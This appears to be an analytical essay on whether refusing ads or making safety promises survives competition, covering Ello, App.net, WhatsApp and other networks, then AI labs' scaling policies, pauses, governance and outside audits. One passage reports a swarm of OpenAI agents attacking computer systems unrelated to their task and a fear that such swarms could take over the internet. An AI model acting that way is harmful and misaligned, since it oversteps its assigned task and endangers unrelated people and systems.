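The market for AI assistants will resemble the search market more closely if phone makers start selling the default assistant position, as they do for search engines. A company with ads could then offer phone makers a share of its revenue from every user, while a company funded by subscriptions could share only the revenue from its paying customers.

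## Social networks that refused advertising

A Kagi subscriber gets the same search results whether or not her friends use Kagi, but a social network that none of her friends use is worth almost nothing to her, however good its policies are for users. This is because social networks have a *network effect*, meaning that they become more valuable to each user as more people use them. Founders who tried to build social networks without ads had less revenue, and they also had to attract people whose friends already used other networks.

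### Ello's million users

Ello opened on 7 August 2014 with 90 users. Seven artists and designers created it, led by Paul Budnitz, who had already started a toy company and a bicycle company. MetaFilter's *Ello?* (2024) reproduces its home page manifesto, which told visitors "You are not a product" and said that advertisers owned their social network and tracked everything they did there.

In September Facebook cracked down on people who used false names, and many of them moved to Ello. Griffith (2014) reported in *An audacious plan to fix the Internet's original sin* that Ello was receiving 40,000 requests to join every hour. By late October Ello had more than a million users and a waiting list of about three million, according to The New York Times' *Ello Enshrines Ad-Free Status in Its Charter and Raises $5.5 Million* (2014).

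Some of the newcomers kept using Ello. The data company RJMetrics examined 160,000 of its users, and Social Media Today published the results. About 20% were active on the fourth, fifth and sixth days after joining. RJMetrics had found a similar rate at Twitter in 2009, while at Jelly, another new app, even the best groups of users were down to 10% by the sixth day. But 36% of Ello's users had never posted, and another 18% had posted only once.

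Rapid sign-ups in a social network's first week are weak evidence of how it will do over the following year. Vice's *People Are Still Using Ello* reported in 2015 that Ello released no official user numbers, although a founder claimed 250,000 new users in one week. Some former users later wrote on the discussion site MetaFilter that they had liked Ello but found too few people there. One gradually stopped using it because hardly anyone was posting, and another forgot about it when the replies stopped.

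### A charter without an income

In September 2014, the writer Andy Baio pointed out that Ello's website did not mention that the company had investors (post copied to GitHub by junosuarez, 2014). A venture capital firm, FreshTracks Capital, had invested $435,000 that January. Venture capitalists usually make their money when a startup goes public or is bought, so Baio expected Ello's investors to push for a sale even if that compromised the company's values. He also predicted that Ello would soon raise much more money.

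A month later, Ello raised $5.5 million and announced on the same day that it had become a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. (Some AI companies now have the same legal form.) The new charter barred the company from ever selling ads or user data, and bound any future owner to the same terms. Ello (2014) claimed that this made it "legally impossible" for investors to require ads.

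Ello's promise to remain ad-free had weak legal protection. Haselton's *Can Ello Legally Promise To Remain Ad-Free?* relays a reader's observation that the owners of two thirds of the shares could change the charter. A buyer who paid in cash could probably avoid even that vote, according to *A Corporate Paradigm Shift* (2016), a guide to public benefit corporations by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Only shareholders could sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, so users could not enforce the promise. In Delaware, where Ello had its charter, shareholders needed to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth to sue.

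Baio's *The Quiet Death of Ello's Big Dreams* (2024), as summarised in Pluralistic's *Brinklump Linkdump* (2024), reports that Ello took more investment and quietly turned itself back into an ordinary company. It then struggled to raise money, and in 2018 the founders sold it, without telling the users, to Talenthouse, an agency that ran design competitions.

Talenthouse later ran short of money too. Music Business Worldwide's *Having raised $80m to date, creator agency Talenthouse alerts investors* reported that a creditor had asked a court to wind up the company, and that Talenthouse had stopped funding several subsidiaries. In June 2023 Ello's servers began returning errors, and nine years of posts and artwork disappeared.

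Baio blames the funding. *The Quiet Death of Ello's Big Dreams*, a response to the article with the same title, quotes him doubting that Ello could ever be in partnership with its community after taking so much venture capital. The charter did fail as a legal barrier, since the owners removed it when they wanted to. But nothing in this history suggests that investors forced ads on a healthy company. Ello ran short of money, and its charter had ruled out the usual way of earning it without providing another.

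Ello planned to sell extra features for a few dollars each. Baio thought the first $435,000 would last until about the end of 2014, so Ello was spending very roughly half a million dollars a year before the surge. At $2 per feature, it would have needed 250,000 sales a year to cover that. If RJMetrics' sample was typical, about 270,000 of the first million users had posted more than three times, and nearly all of them would have had to buy a feature every year.

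Ads might have paid for a small staff at Ello. Facebook took in about $9 per user in 2014, mostly from ads. At that rate, 200,000 regular users would have brought Ello $1.8 million a year, although advertisers usually pay less to reach a small audience.

A stricter charter would have kept ads off Ello, but it would not have paid for the servers. Haselton suggested that Ello could promise to pay every user $1,000 if it ever broke its word. With a million users, that would have been a $1 billion liability, enough to deter any buyer who wanted to sell ads and probably most other buyers.

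A MetaFilter commenter who had worked for a consulting firm that Budnitz hired defended the investors, arguing that Ello would never have existed without venture money. That may well be right, and it makes Baio's point more uncomfortable, because a founder who refuses venture money to avoid betraying users may never manage to build the network.

### How many friends have to move first

An example with invented numbers shows how strongly an established network can hold its users. Suppose a user has 100 friends, all on the established network, and being able to reach each one is worth 10 cents a month to her. The network is then worth $10 a month to her. A new network without ads is worth $2 a month to her even if it is empty, because she dislikes ads and tracking. The $2 is generous, since the search users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment valued having fewer ads at a few cents. She still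 stays on the established network because it is worth $8 a month more to her.

If a share x of her friends has already moved, the new network is worth 2 + 10x dollars to her and the old one 10(1 − x). She prefers the new one when more than 40% of her friends have moved. If the new network also had ads, the threshold would be 50%, so refusing ads lowers it by only ten percentage points.

Now suppose the established network spends some of its ad revenue on features worth $1 a month to her. This raises the threshold from 40% to 45%. The newcomer's task gets harder, but most of the difficulty existed without the ad revenue.

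People can use two networks at once, which makes a new one easier to try, but someone who posts on both will look for replies where most of her friends are. Groups can also move together. If an illustrator has 100 friends on a network and the 60 who are also illustrators all leave, she will follow them and lose touch with the other 40. Ello ended up in a similar position, as a site for artists.

### App.net and Diaspora

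App.net, a service similar to Twitter, charged its users instead of selling advertising. It started in 2012 at $50 a year and raised more than $500,000 from people who paid in advance, so it had paying customers from the start, unlike Ello, which never found them.

By May 2014, App.net had enough renewing members to cover its running costs but not enough to employ anyone full time, co-founder Dalton Caldwell said in a statement quoted in *App.net lays off all employees, open-sources code after too few renewals* (2014). The company laid off its whole staff, including the founders. Revenue kept falling, according to Pixel Envy's *App.net and Micro.blog*, and the service closed in March 2017.

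Caldwell had hoped that outside developers would build apps for App.net that would attract members. More developers came than expected, but they found too few customers. In Tsai (2017), *App.net Is Shutting Down*, Caldwell calls this a "chicken-and-egg issue", a network effect between two groups that were each waiting for the other to grow.

A fee also hurts a social network more than a search engine. If 19 out of 20 people refuse to pay, Kagi loses their money but still works just as well for the one who pays. On App.net, that person would have found only five of her 100 friends. Using the invented figures above, the service would have been worth $2.50 a month to her, including $2 for having no ads, but it cost more than $4.

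Diaspora is a social network designed to have no owner. Four students at New York University asked for $10,000 on Kickstarter in 2010 to build it and received about $200,000. Their software let anyone run a server and connect it to the others, so no company could sell the network or fill it with ads. In 2012 the founders handed the project to volunteers, who have kept it running with few users.

This design solved the problem that Ello's charter could not, since there were no shareholders who could vote to reverse the policy. It also left nobody in charge of other kinds of safety. When supporters of Islamic State moved to Diaspora in 2014, after Twitter had removed them, the project's developers could not delete their posts and had to ask the people who ran the individual servers to do it.

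### WhatsApp's sale

WhatsApp refused ads and still became enormous. It found a user's friends through her phone's address book, and it was useful even if only a few of them had it, because it saved her the price of text messages. Its founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, had worked at Yahoo and disliked advertising. They explained in a 2012 blog post why they would not sell ads, and they charged many users a dollar a year instead.

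In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp for about $19 billion, or about $42 for each of its 450 million users. WhatsApp's revenue in 2013 had been $10.2 million, about 2 cents per user. Jan Koum, WhatsApp's co-founder, promised that nothing would change and that there would still be no ads.

In 2016 WhatsApp dropped its fee and began sharing users' phone numbers and other data with Facebook, partly to improve the ads on Facebook. The next year the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for giving misleading information during the merger review about whether it could match Facebook and WhatsApp accounts. Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018. In June 2025 WhatsApp announced ads in a tab separate from private chats.

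Some protections for users lasted or improved under the new owner. WhatsApp finished encrypting all its messages in 2016, so that not even the company could read them. Its promise not to show ads also lasted 11 years after the sale, which is longer than Ello existed.

Advertising had made Facebook rich enough to buy WhatsApp for more than 1,800 times WhatsApp's yearly revenue, though it had not won over WhatsApp's users. This is still crowding out, because the safer firm sold itself and later gave up the safer practice, but the two-firm model doesn't cover it. In that model a careful firm is in danger when it falls behind, whereas WhatsApp attracted a buyer because it was doing so well.

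### Mastodon and Bluesky

Like Diaspora, Mastodon has independent servers, many run by volunteers, and relies on donations instead of ads. It grew when Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, which gave large groups of people a reason to leave together. According to an interview in *How Mastodon Made Friends With Meta* (2024), it had 200,000 active users before the rush, 1.6 million at the peak in early 2023 and 1 million a year later. The interviewee recalled that about half of those who signed up in January 2023 were still active after a year.

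Bluesky, which began as a project inside Twitter, passed 40 million registered accounts in late 2025. That total includes people who have stopped using it, so it is not comparable with Mastodon's count of active users. Bluesky's funding has been closer to Ello's. The company is a public benefit corporation that grew without ads, and it raised $8 million from investors in 2023 and another $15 million in 2024.

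Carrigan (2025), in *Why public benefit corporations won't fix the ethics of platform capitalism*, expects those investors to get their way. He points out that Bluesky had not committed to a path towards federation, a network of independent servers, while it was still fairly free to do so. Bluesky's software does let people move their accounts to another host, which Ello's never did. If many independent hosts existed, users could leave together when the company broke a promise, which would protect them better than a charter they cannot enforce.

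Meta, Facebook's parent company, launched Threads as an alternative to Twitter in July 2023. Like Mastodon and Bluesky, Threads started without ads, but it grew far faster than either. In five days, 100 million people signed up, because anyone with an Instagram account could join and follow the people they already followed on Instagram. Meta introduced ads on Threads in 2025.

### When Facebook was the careful firm

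Srinivasan (2019) argues in *The Antitrust Case Against Facebook* that Facebook, then a newcomer, beat MySpace and other rivals partly because it offered more privacy. At its launch in 2004, it admitted only students with a university email address, and it promised in an early privacy policy not to use cookies to collect private information.

While people still had alternatives, Facebook had to back down when users objected to what it did. In 2007 it introduced Beacon, which told users' friends what they had bought on other websites. After protests, Facebook let people turn Beacon off and later shut it down. In 2009 it gave users a vote on changes to its rules.

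Facebook ended those votes in 2012, after a final vote on whether to abolish them. About 670,000 people took part and 88% opposed the changes, but the result would have been binding only if 30% of all users, about 300 million people, had voted. In June 2014 Facebook announced that it would use people's browsing on other websites to target ads. Srinivasan notes in WNYC's *The Cost of Facebook's Monopoly is User Privacy* (2020) that Google left the social media market in the same month.

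This reverses the usual story, in which a careful firm lowers its standards because a less careful rival is taking its customers. If Srinivasan is right, competition kept Facebook's standards up, and the company was able to lower them and track its users once they had nowhere else to go. A policy that shielded a careful market leader from competitors could then remove its reason to be careful.

The timing does not fit the argument neatly. Google announced in June 2014 that it was closing Orkut, an older network, but it kept its main one, Google+, open to the public until 2019. Facebook had also gone public in 2012, and its new shareholders wanted more ad revenue whether or not rivals remained. Students may have joined Facebook in 2004 because their classmates had, or because it was tidier than MySpace, without thinking much about cookies.

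Lawyers dispute the antitrust claim as well, for example in *Facebook Is Not An Illegal Monopoly* (Limarzi, 2020). In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the US government had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly, partly because the company now competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's time.

Competition from TikTok has not brought the old privacy promises back. Facebook and Instagram responded with more short videos chosen by algorithm. Competition seems to protect a kind of safety only while users compare products on it, and people choosing between video feeds mostly compare how entertaining they are.

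### What toxic posts are worth

A network that sells ads earns more when people stay longer, much as a chatbot company may gain from training for engagement. Insults and abuse can keep people reading. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited Facebook, Twitter and YouTube users to install a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group and hid nothing from the others.

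An automatic classifier marked 6.6% of the content as toxic. People who no longer saw it consumed 23% less content on Facebook, even after allowing for the posts the extension removed. On Twitter, where the researchers could count ads, people saw 9.2% fewer. Their own posts were also less toxic on both sites.

For a network funded by ads, a 9.2% loss is close to the 10% edge in the two-firm model and more than twice what ads were adding to OpenAI's revenue before the 2026 holidays. A network funded by subscriptions or donations would lose much less because its revenue doesn't depend directly on how long people use it, so refusing ads also lowers the cost of another kind of safety.

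The experiment may overstate how much a network loses by removing abuse. It changed only what participants saw, while everyone else kept posting as before. If a whole network removed abuse, people would also write less of it, and some users driven away by harassment might return. The six-week test, run on desktop browsers, was too short to detect these effects.

### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

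*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) used TikTok and Instagram to test the common assumption that heavy use of a product shows people are glad it exists. The researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept using theirs, and then asked about a deactivation that included the other students. The students had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers might act on their choices.

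| | To leave alone | For everyone to leave, themselves included |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Users wanted to receive $59 | Users would pay $28 |
| Instagram | Users wanted to receive $47 | Users would pay $10 |

These are averages, and many students did want the apps to stay. But the two TikTok figures together imply that the average user would be $87 worse off as the only person off TikTok than if nobody used it. She stays mostly to avoid being left out, and TikTok can still collect ad revenue from her.

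The students' answers about a campus without TikTok are partly guesses, because hardly any of them had experienced one. Even so, the result helps explain why so many people complained about Facebook in 2014 but so few left for good. An ad-free rival had to win users over one at a time, although many would have preferred to leave together.

### Money or missing friends

Google+ is the best test of whether more revenue would have saved Ello. Google, one of the richest companies in the world, opened it in 2011, showed no ads in its feed, and promoted it to people who already used Google's email and video services. In 2018 Google admitted that 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. The following year it closed the consumer version, which had other faults but did not lack money.

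Ello would therefore probably have stayed small under any business model. Its refusal to sell ads mattered later, because it left Ello without enough income to survive as a small network. At App.net, the effect of refusing ads is harder to separate from network effects, because the fee that replaced advertising also kept members' friends from joining. Diaspora had a small payroll, so its failure to grow was due more to network effects than to a lack of ad revenue. Its software, which was harder to use than Facebook's, probably contributed too. Only WhatsApp lost its independence because of a rival's ad revenue, and it had already overcome the network effects that kept the others small.

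Someone who prefers Claude to ChatGPT does not have to persuade her friends to switch, so the failure of Ello and App.net is weak evidence that a careful chatbot company will fail. WhatsApp's sale is the more relevant precedent. Few companies could now afford to buy Anthropic, but a smaller developer with a good product and strict principles could still receive an offer its owners would find very hard to refuse.

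## Voluntary safety commitments under competition

Ello wrote its refusal to sell ads into a charter, but it still had to pay for its servers. An AI company that promises to hold back a dangerous model has a similar problem. It can keep the promise for long only if it can afford to while its rivals don't change their behavior, or if the promise leads them to be more careful too.

### What a believable promise can do

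The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the race to AGI. In that model, if one firm convincingly commits to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

In the earlier AGI example, winning is worth 1 and every firm loses 2 in a catastrophe. Without any promise, two firms each put 14% of their resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe is also 14%. If one firm binds itself to 10%, the other cuts its share to about 12%, because it can now win with less speed and has more reason to be careful as the more likely winner.

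| What happens | Promising firm's payoff | Rival's payoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody promises anything | 0.14 | 0.14 | 14.3% |
| The firm keeps its promise and the rival believes it | 0.18 | 0.26 | 11.3% |
| The firm keeps its promise but the rival does not believe it | 0.12 | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| The rival believes the promise but the firm secretly breaks it | 0.19 | 0.16 | 12.9% |

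A promise to slow down benefits the firm that makes it only if its rival believes it. If the firm keeps its promise and the rival doesn't slow down, the firm is worse off than if it had promised nothing. The rival has reason to doubt the promise, because once the rival slows down, the firm would gain a little by secretly speeding up again. The rival also gains more from the promise than the firm does, so each would prefer the other to promise first.

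A rival can reasonably believe a firm's promise if the rival can check that the firm is keeping it, or if the firm would lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

### What the companies promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The 16 included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, according to Longterm Wiki. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to define a level of risk it would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

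The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose rivals go ahead. But each company sets its own thresholds and largely judges for itself whether it has crossed them, so a company under pressure can comply with the text by changing a threshold.

In April 2025, OpenAI added an explicit exception to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that determines which safeguards its models need. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It reasoned that such a release would raise the danger for everyone, so OpenAI's own safeguards would do less to reduce it. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

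That last condition limits how far standards can fall. If every developer had the same clause, none could undercut the others, and their standards would stop falling just above those of a developer with no policy. But the most careless company would still set the level for the rest, much as in Polborn's model.

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. The company called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI explains that under the original version, Anthropic had to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But Anthropic said in a footnote to the policy that it might lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

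The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* turned the exception into the main design by separating what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

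Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected careless rivals to overtake it, though it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". The models of racing firms predict this kind of early retreat.

Competition was one reason. Another was that the old policy depended on knowing when a model had become dangerous, and Anthropic found that it often could not tell. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

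The revision kept Anthropic's existing safeguards, such as its filters against help with biological weapons. It added reports on the risks of the company's models every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals, which the company says are not "hard commitments". It removed the promise to stop. Rivals may never have fully believed that promise, because it would have been very expensive to keep, and after February they had no reason to believe it.

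### How well they kept their word

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the American government in 2023. On average, the companies earned just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters from theft, where the average score was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

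Wang and colleagues could score only what companies disclosed, and some companies may have good security they do not describe in public. But rivals cannot see undisclosed precautions either, so these do little to persuade them to be careful.

Companies were also slow to let outsiders test their models. At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, four major developers agreed to give government testers access before release. Almost six months later, three of them had not done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

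Companies have a better record of keeping promises to publish something. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Some companies published late. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version of its framework and published it in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety document on the model, and said the early release was experimental.

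In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to that share, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. The chips the team did not get could be used to serve customers or train the next product. Safety documents don't take comparable resources from the business, which probably explains why companies have kept their promises about documents more reliably.

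A company can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it first. Anthropic publicly lists the changes to its commitments. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new danger level before its models reached the level below.

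In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next models so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later the company released the first model under that standard. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question did not depend much on theft. That may be correct, but a change made so soon before a release could look like an attempt to avoid delaying it.

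The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was the fifth version since February. Such frequent revision makes the policy hard for a rival to rely on, though it is sensible when the technology changes so quickly, and not every change weakened the policy.

### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic showed restraint with Claude Mythos Preview, although it had a valuable product to sell. The model was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced it but gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses.

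Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, relays Amodei's account that Anthropic first had models of Claude Fable 5's class in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Claude Fable 5, the June model, passed some requests to a weaker model. Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

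Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in its ability to exploit flaws. Anthropic held the model back for about four months, more than half of that lead, although its lead over the nearest rival may have been different.

Anthropic has not said how much revenue the delay cost it. Based on its quarterly accounts, its revenue between February and early June was very roughly $12 billion. If general access would have raised sales by 10%, a figure invented for illustration, the delay cost a little over $1 billion in revenue. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic did not have enough chips to offer the model to everyone.

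The company could bear such a loss. Its older models still helped more than double its revenue in the second quarter. It could also use Mythos for its own research before releasing it to the public, so the delay did not have to slow the research loop, where a lost month probably matters most.

The delay does not seem to have held rivals back. In early October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. By then the selected organisations had had about six months to repair their software. That head start makes the promise useful even if no rival does the same.

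Amodei listed the four-month delay of Mythos among nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. The list also included the company's strict filters on biology, which rivals sometimes use against it in their sales pitches. He was defending Anthropic against Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, so he had reason to choose flattering examples. But outsiders can largely check the delay, unlike most of what a company says about its caution.

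### Calls to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet.

He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, a burden it could bear alone. Agreeing on a common pace is harder, partly because competition law may restrict such agreements.

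Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, quickly joined Anthropic in endorsing a possible pause. Such an endorsement requires no sacrifice until a company actually pauses.

By 30 November, Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The start moved from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

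Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. At that rate, a company six weeks behind has about 16% less revenue on any given day than it would have had on schedule. This is an upper limit, because customers keep buying the existing models, but even a quarter of that loss would equal the 4% that ads were adding to OpenAI's revenue before the holidays.

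A second measure would set Anthropic back much less. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. If it trained four such models a year, and each sped up research by 20% compared with the one before (both figures are invented), it would lose less than two weeks of research a year, because it can keep using the older model during each wait. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit.

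OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) adds that the proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or how a company would pass the check. OpenAI also said that it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, that this had hurt its competitive position, and that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

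Companies that agree on a limit need a way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and published OpenAI's own record of it. He conceded that publishing it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

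On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing Anthropic's record. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offers to work on shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to write code and solve problems. Companies could easily game it. A limit on loss would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, so capabilities could keep rising while loss stayed the same.

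This exchange is the best sign so far that one company's openness can lead another to be open too. Each company gave its main rival information it would normally keep secret. Such disclosure is useful even without an agreed limit, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model restraint is easier to sustain when firms can quickly see each other's capabilities. It is less clear whether Anthropic's promises led OpenAI to pause, since the attack by OpenAI's own agents gave the company a good reason to pause whatever its rivals did.

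Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes recruitment as another way to influence rivals. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. The method should work best for practices that require little sacrifice, since a rival will not give up months of progress to win over a few engineers.

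### Making a promise harder to drop

A company's legal form does little to bind it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, as Ello was, and OpenAI's commercial arm became one in October 2025. Directors of such a company have wide discretion over how much profit to give up for the public's benefit, and the company can also drop the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had done so by May 2024, little more than a year after its founding, without announcing it.

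Anthropic has added two further layers of governance, which Fortune described in October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven founders hold, through their own company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They keep that power until the number of founders in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

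Anthropic's governance structure matters more now that the company has sold shares to the public. Mills points out that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep producing better models to justify their valuations. Under this structure, impatient shareholders can sell their stock but cannot elect a board that wants ads or force a sale to a richer rival.

The structure does not stop the people who made the promises from abandoning them. Google's founders were still in charge when the company began to sell the ads they had warned about. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. These rules were in place when the company gave up its promise to pause. The trust could in principle replace directors who approved changes that went too far, but Anthropic can amend the trust's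 powers.

A board's formal power may be useless if a rival can hire the company's staff. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him, but standing by its decision would have left the non-profit in control of a company with few employees.

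Outside audits let rivals and the public know whether a company is keeping its word. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the share of Anthropic's research done by AI and how the company divides its computing power.

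The evaluators will probably learn more than they can disclose. When METR assessed Anthropic in the autumn, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing information, and it could share its main conclusions about risk. A rival would need the details to know whether Anthropic is really showing restraint, but those details might also help the rival build a better model, so it has to trust the auditor.

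Olson reports that sceptics think METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic disqualify it as an evaluator. Safety organisations often employ former staff of the companies they assess and use those companies' models for free. Some people with connections in Washington have told Axios they are thinking of founding their own evaluators.

A company can also make its promise depend on what its rivals do. In the AGI example, suppose each firm agrees to put only 5% of its resources into speed if the other does too. Each then has a payoff of 0.38, about twice what a one-sided promise would bring, and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. Either firm could raise its payoff to 0.43 by secretly putting 9% into speed again. The agreement can hold if each firm would soon notice a breach and respond, because both payoffs would then fall back to 0.14.

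Anthropic's policy now includes promises of this kind. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, it will try to do so, but it won't necessarily delay.

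These promises leave a large gap, because neither promised delay applies when companies are level and one of them is careless. Dafoe expects firms to neglect safety most when they are level, and Amodei's remark that the leaders are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that Anthropic cannot count on a clear lead. Anthropic need not keep its promise to match the others if even one competitor is reckless or has safety measures that Anthropic cannot verify.

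OpenAI's clause is also conditional, but it lets standards fall when a rival's do, whereas Anthropic's promises make them rise. The two could work together. A developer tempted to release a system without safeguards might hesitate if it knew that others would then loosen theirs. But a mistake, such as a false report about a rival's safeguards, could lead several companies to lower their standards needlessly. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts first is a sensible precaution.

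### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the companies calling for a slowdown would profit from it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it asks others to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. David Sacks has repeatedly called the push for regulation an attempt at "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He and the investor Bill Gurley have pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Another investor, Gavin Baker, believes that Amodei is sincere but that the proposals would help Anthropic in the long run.

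Other critics think the companies promise too little. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that leading companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve their models. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices far from adequate.

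Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but says it can also do more to raise other companies' safety standards. He argues that stopping development altogether would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Against the charge of self-interest, he says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead. The company also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs, which suggests that its main aim is not to keep them out of the market.

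A firm can sincerely want common limits to make the race safer and also want them to protect its profits. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends mostly on which companies it covers. If it covers only the four American companies that endorsed a possible pause, it would hurt them by giving everyone behind them a chance to catch up, including Chinese developers, whose best models are only some months behind. To keep their lead, they would need governments to hold back newcomers or keep Chinese models out of the American market. Olson writes that such a ban might make many American businesses revolt. Some of them use Chinese models to save money and to guard against possible competition from the leading labs.

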